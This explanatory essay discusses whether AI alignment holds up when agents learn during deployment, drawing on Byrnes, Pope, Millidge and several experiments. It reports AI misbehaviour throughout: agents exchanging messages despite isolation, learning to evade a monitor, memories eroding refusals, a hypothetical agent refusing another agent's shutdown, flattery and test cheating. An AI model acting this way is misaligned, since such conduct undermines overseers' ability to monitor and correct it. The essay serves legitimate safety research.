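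Byrnes describes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who have both argued that selection's alignment of humans held up fairly well, since humans have not gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes answers that the story never specifies what Ev ultimately cared about, so nobody can tell whether she would be pleased. He concludes only that she would be surprised. A surprise can be harmless, but this conclusion still counts against assuming that good behaviour in tests will continue.

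A commenter on Byrnes's review made a different objection, that developers give models a much more detailed specification than Ev gave humans. The training text includes millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did, as well as court judgments and works of philosophy. Byrnes himself says that developers can also inspect and supervise their systems. He thinks supervision during use could make a big difference, but doubts that testing beforehand can show how an agent will respond to ideas it has not had yet.

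Pope has an objection that applies to Ev as well as to selection. Each child's brain starts learning afresh, and today it learns from sweets and video games. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, so their different behaviour does not show that a trained system's values fail when conditions change. This is reassuring about a model whose weights and memory stay fixed, but less so about an agent that learns on the job, because such an agent is training on new data.

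### Pope's three conditions

Pope lists three conditions a developer would have to meet to repeat the human case for the same reasons. Current deployment only partly meets them.

| Condition | Human evolution | Current deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The inner learner's objective omits the outer goal (for AI, human values) | Brains learn from prediction errors and innate rewards, which do not mention genetic fitness | Depends on what the agent learns from |
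| The inner learner has about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process | About 1.2 billion brain updates per generation, by Pope's count | Far from met by a single agent's memory |
| The inner learner runs without supervision | Selection does not step in when an animal learns the wrong thing | Supervision exists but has gaps |

An agent that learns from its context usually has no separate objective and relies on the aims and habits that training gave it, including whatever concern for users the developer instilled. Cursor's coding model learns from customers' reactions, which reflect some of what people value. A company that lets an agent adapt to maximize sales or engagement comes closer to Pope's condition.

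Pope suggests checking the balance of optimization power by looking for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the outer process. If an agent saved 20 notes a day and its developer released a new model every three months, the notes would change 1,800 times per release. If a million agents wrote to one shared memory, it would change 1.8 billion times per release. That would reach Pope's number, but saving a note is a much cruder step than updating a brain, and each release also involves many training steps. Pope adds that researchers have tried training methods with an inner learning loop. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation inside the loop as outside, and later work got about the same performance with almost none inside.

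Supervision varies more than the other conditions. Cursor tests each version of its model, and Claude Code's users can read and delete its notes. But AI companies do not normally train on their business customers' sessions, and METR found that agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages despite an attempt to isolate them.

Deployment therefore resembles the human case only weakly. But the conditions describe only one way for capability to grow quickly. Pope writes that AI systems might also speed up AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. For example, a system might run its own biological experiments in quick succession and learn from the results.

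Pope considers the search for new data the riskier of the two, because models get their values mainly from data and strange feedback loops could lead them away from human values. He still expects alignment mostly to carry over. He argues that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, and that alignment techniques still work on models trained on an enormous variety of internet text. For AI research, he compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent technical advances, expected no pair to conflict badly, and proposed experiments to check.

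Pope's argument from internet text is weaker when applied to deployment. Developers normally do most alignment training after a model has learned from that text, so the training can correct much of what the model learned. An agent that learns on the job encounters new data after most of its alignment training. He also concedes that the long-term effects of training models on other models' outputs are harder to predict.

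### Judging what is good and bringing it about

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues for the reverse of Yudkowsky's asymmetry, on the grounds that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, much as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. The reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers are often a small addition to a much larger network, yet they work well. Millidge adds that a system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad and usually do fine, whereas acting successfully under uncertainty requires the right amount of exploration. And because people discuss their values constantly, a model learns much about them in pretraining.

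These arguments make it unlikely that a very capable model would fail simply because it misunderstands what people want. But a model could understand a value without acting on it, just as a swindler may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle is not confusion about what supervisors want, and that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour. Millidge does not claim to know exactly how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. He also warns that a model trained directly against a reward model may find cases that the reward model misjudges.

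Experiments can test whether trained conduct carries over. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computing power. For one, they replaced 5 percent of the usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better than the other on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

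In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is good evidence that alignment can extend to subjects that alignment training did not cover. But the researchers changed the subject of the tests without changing the model's abilities. A harder case would be a model that had learned for months after its alignment training and could do things its developer had never tested.

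### What social feedback teaches

Feedback from other people might solve the problem by itself, since it can teach values along with skills. A parent who tells a child to stop swinging a stick because it might hurt his sister teaches him about both sticks and other people. If unobserved feedback is often like this, a learner's values could develop together with its abilities.

Millidge argues that judgment develops early in children, before ability. They know what they want and notice when they are not getting it, even in new situations, long before they can get it themselves. He cites no developmental research for this, and knowing what you want is different from wanting what your parents want. The observation supports his view that judgment comes first, but it does not show that children adopt the values of those who correct them.

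Byrnes traces people's most cherished values to innate social instincts. If he is right, a scolding can teach kindness because the child already cares about other people's feelings and approval. It can also teach the child to avoid getting caught. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, mentions people who remember first learning that a lie could get them what they wanted. The lesson a learner takes from social feedback therefore depends partly on the drives it already has.

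Social feedback also conveys the values of the people who give it, which may differ from the designer's. Ev's humans learned from one another to admire small families and video games. In her view, social feedback helped lead them astray, even though it taught them real values.

In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same difficult conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the chosen traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Conversations about moral problems were not enough without feedback that scored the model's conduct. A user's thumbs-up is closer to a reward for general helpfulness, and in the GPT-4o episode such ratings probably encouraged flattery.

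Customers may also teach an agent things its developer would reject. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, describes research by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. The agent received accurate feedback about what the student wanted, but a teacher would have given very different feedback. Social feedback can preserve good values when the people giving it share those values and can see what the agent did. Ordinary use does not guarantee these conditions.

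### How memory can change what a goal means

Herd argues that an agent's behavior can change even if its stated goals do not, because its beliefs determine how it applies those goals. For example, someone who learns as a child that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without adopting a new concern for animals. Similarly, an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. It might then refuse to shut down another agent because it considers the shutdown harmful.

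This complicates Yudkowsky's distinction between beliefs and goals. No experiment will settle whom an agent should count as a person in the way that observation can quickly correct a belief about blood pressure. Herd thinks developers would find it hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful learning. In 2025 he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way that worried him. Claude Code now selects which preferences and corrections to save, though its notes are mostly practical.

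*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. The most direct is that the developer loses control over what the agent learns from. A developer can remove a training exercise that rewards cheating, but cannot screen every job its customers assign. The post compares this to people paid by the hour who become less honest about their hours.

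Values can also change through value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its existing values as examples of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone with ordinary moral views may become a utilitarian and judge everything by its effect on total welfare. When helpfulness conflicts with honesty, an agent might do something similar by deciding which matters more in general and saving the answer. This could improve its values or be disastrous. Because this kind of change needs no outside feedback, a developer could record every user's reply and still miss it.

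Values could also spread between agents through shared memories or weight updates. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that an agent with long-term ambitions has a motive to pass them on to future agents, so ambitious values may spread more easily than others. The messages METR studied show that agents can share discoveries without permission, but are not evidence that lasting goals spread this way.

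The post acknowledges that all of these risks are much smaller when the changes are limited and a person can read them. It adds that readable memories would help developers notice a change in an agent's goals, and that faster learning could also let them correct bad behaviour sooner.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Safety training is usually among the last things to change a model before people use it. The 2026 post calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning during use removes it. For example, a developer may keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but an agent may find it during use and remember it. An agent that learns from a monitoring model's scores may also learn to get past the monitor.

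The order of training seems to matter. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another on documents about systems that behaved badly. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training. The documents clearly affected answers to questions that closely resembled them. In more realistic conversations, the two models scored about the same on most tests, and on agentic tasks they did not differ significantly on average. The later reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents. The study covered one model size and one kind of document, so the effects of other methods might last longer.

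But later training does not always erase the effects of earlier training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, then gave them a broader test of misalignment. The score of the model previously rewarded for good conduct fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewarded traits. Developers could also repeat safety training so that it always comes last. The 2026 post suggests doing a small amount before each daily release.

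Changes after release can also make a safety test less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then updates its weights as people use it. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will refuse less often. Suppose 99 of every 100 users who object are honest. Giving way satisfies all 100, and the harm the dishonest user causes happens outside the conversation, so it doesn't show up in the feedback.

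The article excludes memory features on the grounds that a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to consider weight changes more serious, but it doesn't justify assuming that tests of a fixed model cover a model with a growing memory. Someone has to notice a harmful note before deleting it. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, stored summaries alone nearly halved an agent's refusals of malicious requests.

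The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not reached leading models at scale. Cursor's system, described two months later, closely resembles CodeBot, but Cursor tests each version before customers get it. This makes the evaluation problem less severe, because the tested weights are the ones people use. Still, a thorough safety evaluation would be hard to complete in a five-hour cycle. The article proposes limiting how far a model may drift before it must be retested, and regularly checking that the internal mechanisms behind its refusals are intact. According to the article, methods for tracking those mechanisms through many updates do not yet exist.

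### Points of disagreement

The two sides disagree mainly about whether training produces the intended goal or one that merely matches it in the cases developers test, rather than about the size of the gap in feedback. A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* observed that Pope would concede a good deal if AI training left a large gap, but that a small gap would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. On the question of which goal training produces, Jagadeesh and colleagues' results favour the optimists, as far as tests on today's models can.

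They also disagree about whether an agent with a good goal would keep it after making its own discoveries. Byrnes reports Soares's argument that open-ended discovery requires an agent to reflect on its own thinking, and that this reflection leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes is not sure he accepts the argument, and considers the outcome neither safe by default nor hopeless. An optimist can reply that a well-meaning agent would use its discoveries to pursue its existing aims. Experiments in which an agent learns new facts do not settle the disagreement, because Soares's argument is about agents that develop entirely new ways of thinking.

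Another dispute is about how closely people will supervise future AI systems. Byrnes thinks many optimists extrapolate from current practice, in which a person usually checks a model's ideas and decides which to keep. He expects companies to eventually build systems that do this themselves. If people stay involved at each step, they can correct an agent's goals as new options appear, and the comparison with Ev becomes much weaker.

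Part of Byrnes's case is now out of date. In January 2025 he wrote that publicly available models could not, to any significant degree, generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. He noted in particular that they had no lasting store of knowledge from which they could remove a mistake. Since then, ChatGPT has begun to revise its memories in the background, Claude Code keeps notes that it can correct, and Cursor updates its model's weights from live use. These systems select and build on what they learn in a limited way, mostly by recording preferences and practical lessons.

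Byrnes has since described a more demanding standard, quoted in the 2026 post, which he calls open-ended continual learning. It means inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on those, without human input. He believes that language models cannot do this at all, and that if he is wrong, they would need continual changes to their weights. He expects the sharp left turn only after AI meets this standard, so the good behaviour of current models cannot refute his prediction, and their failures do little to confirm it.

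*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes an experiment that could narrow the dispute sooner. Researchers would train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well their alignment holds up in an unfamiliar situation. To test premise 4, the agents would also have to end up equally capable, because otherwise a difference in behavior might only reflect a difference in ability.
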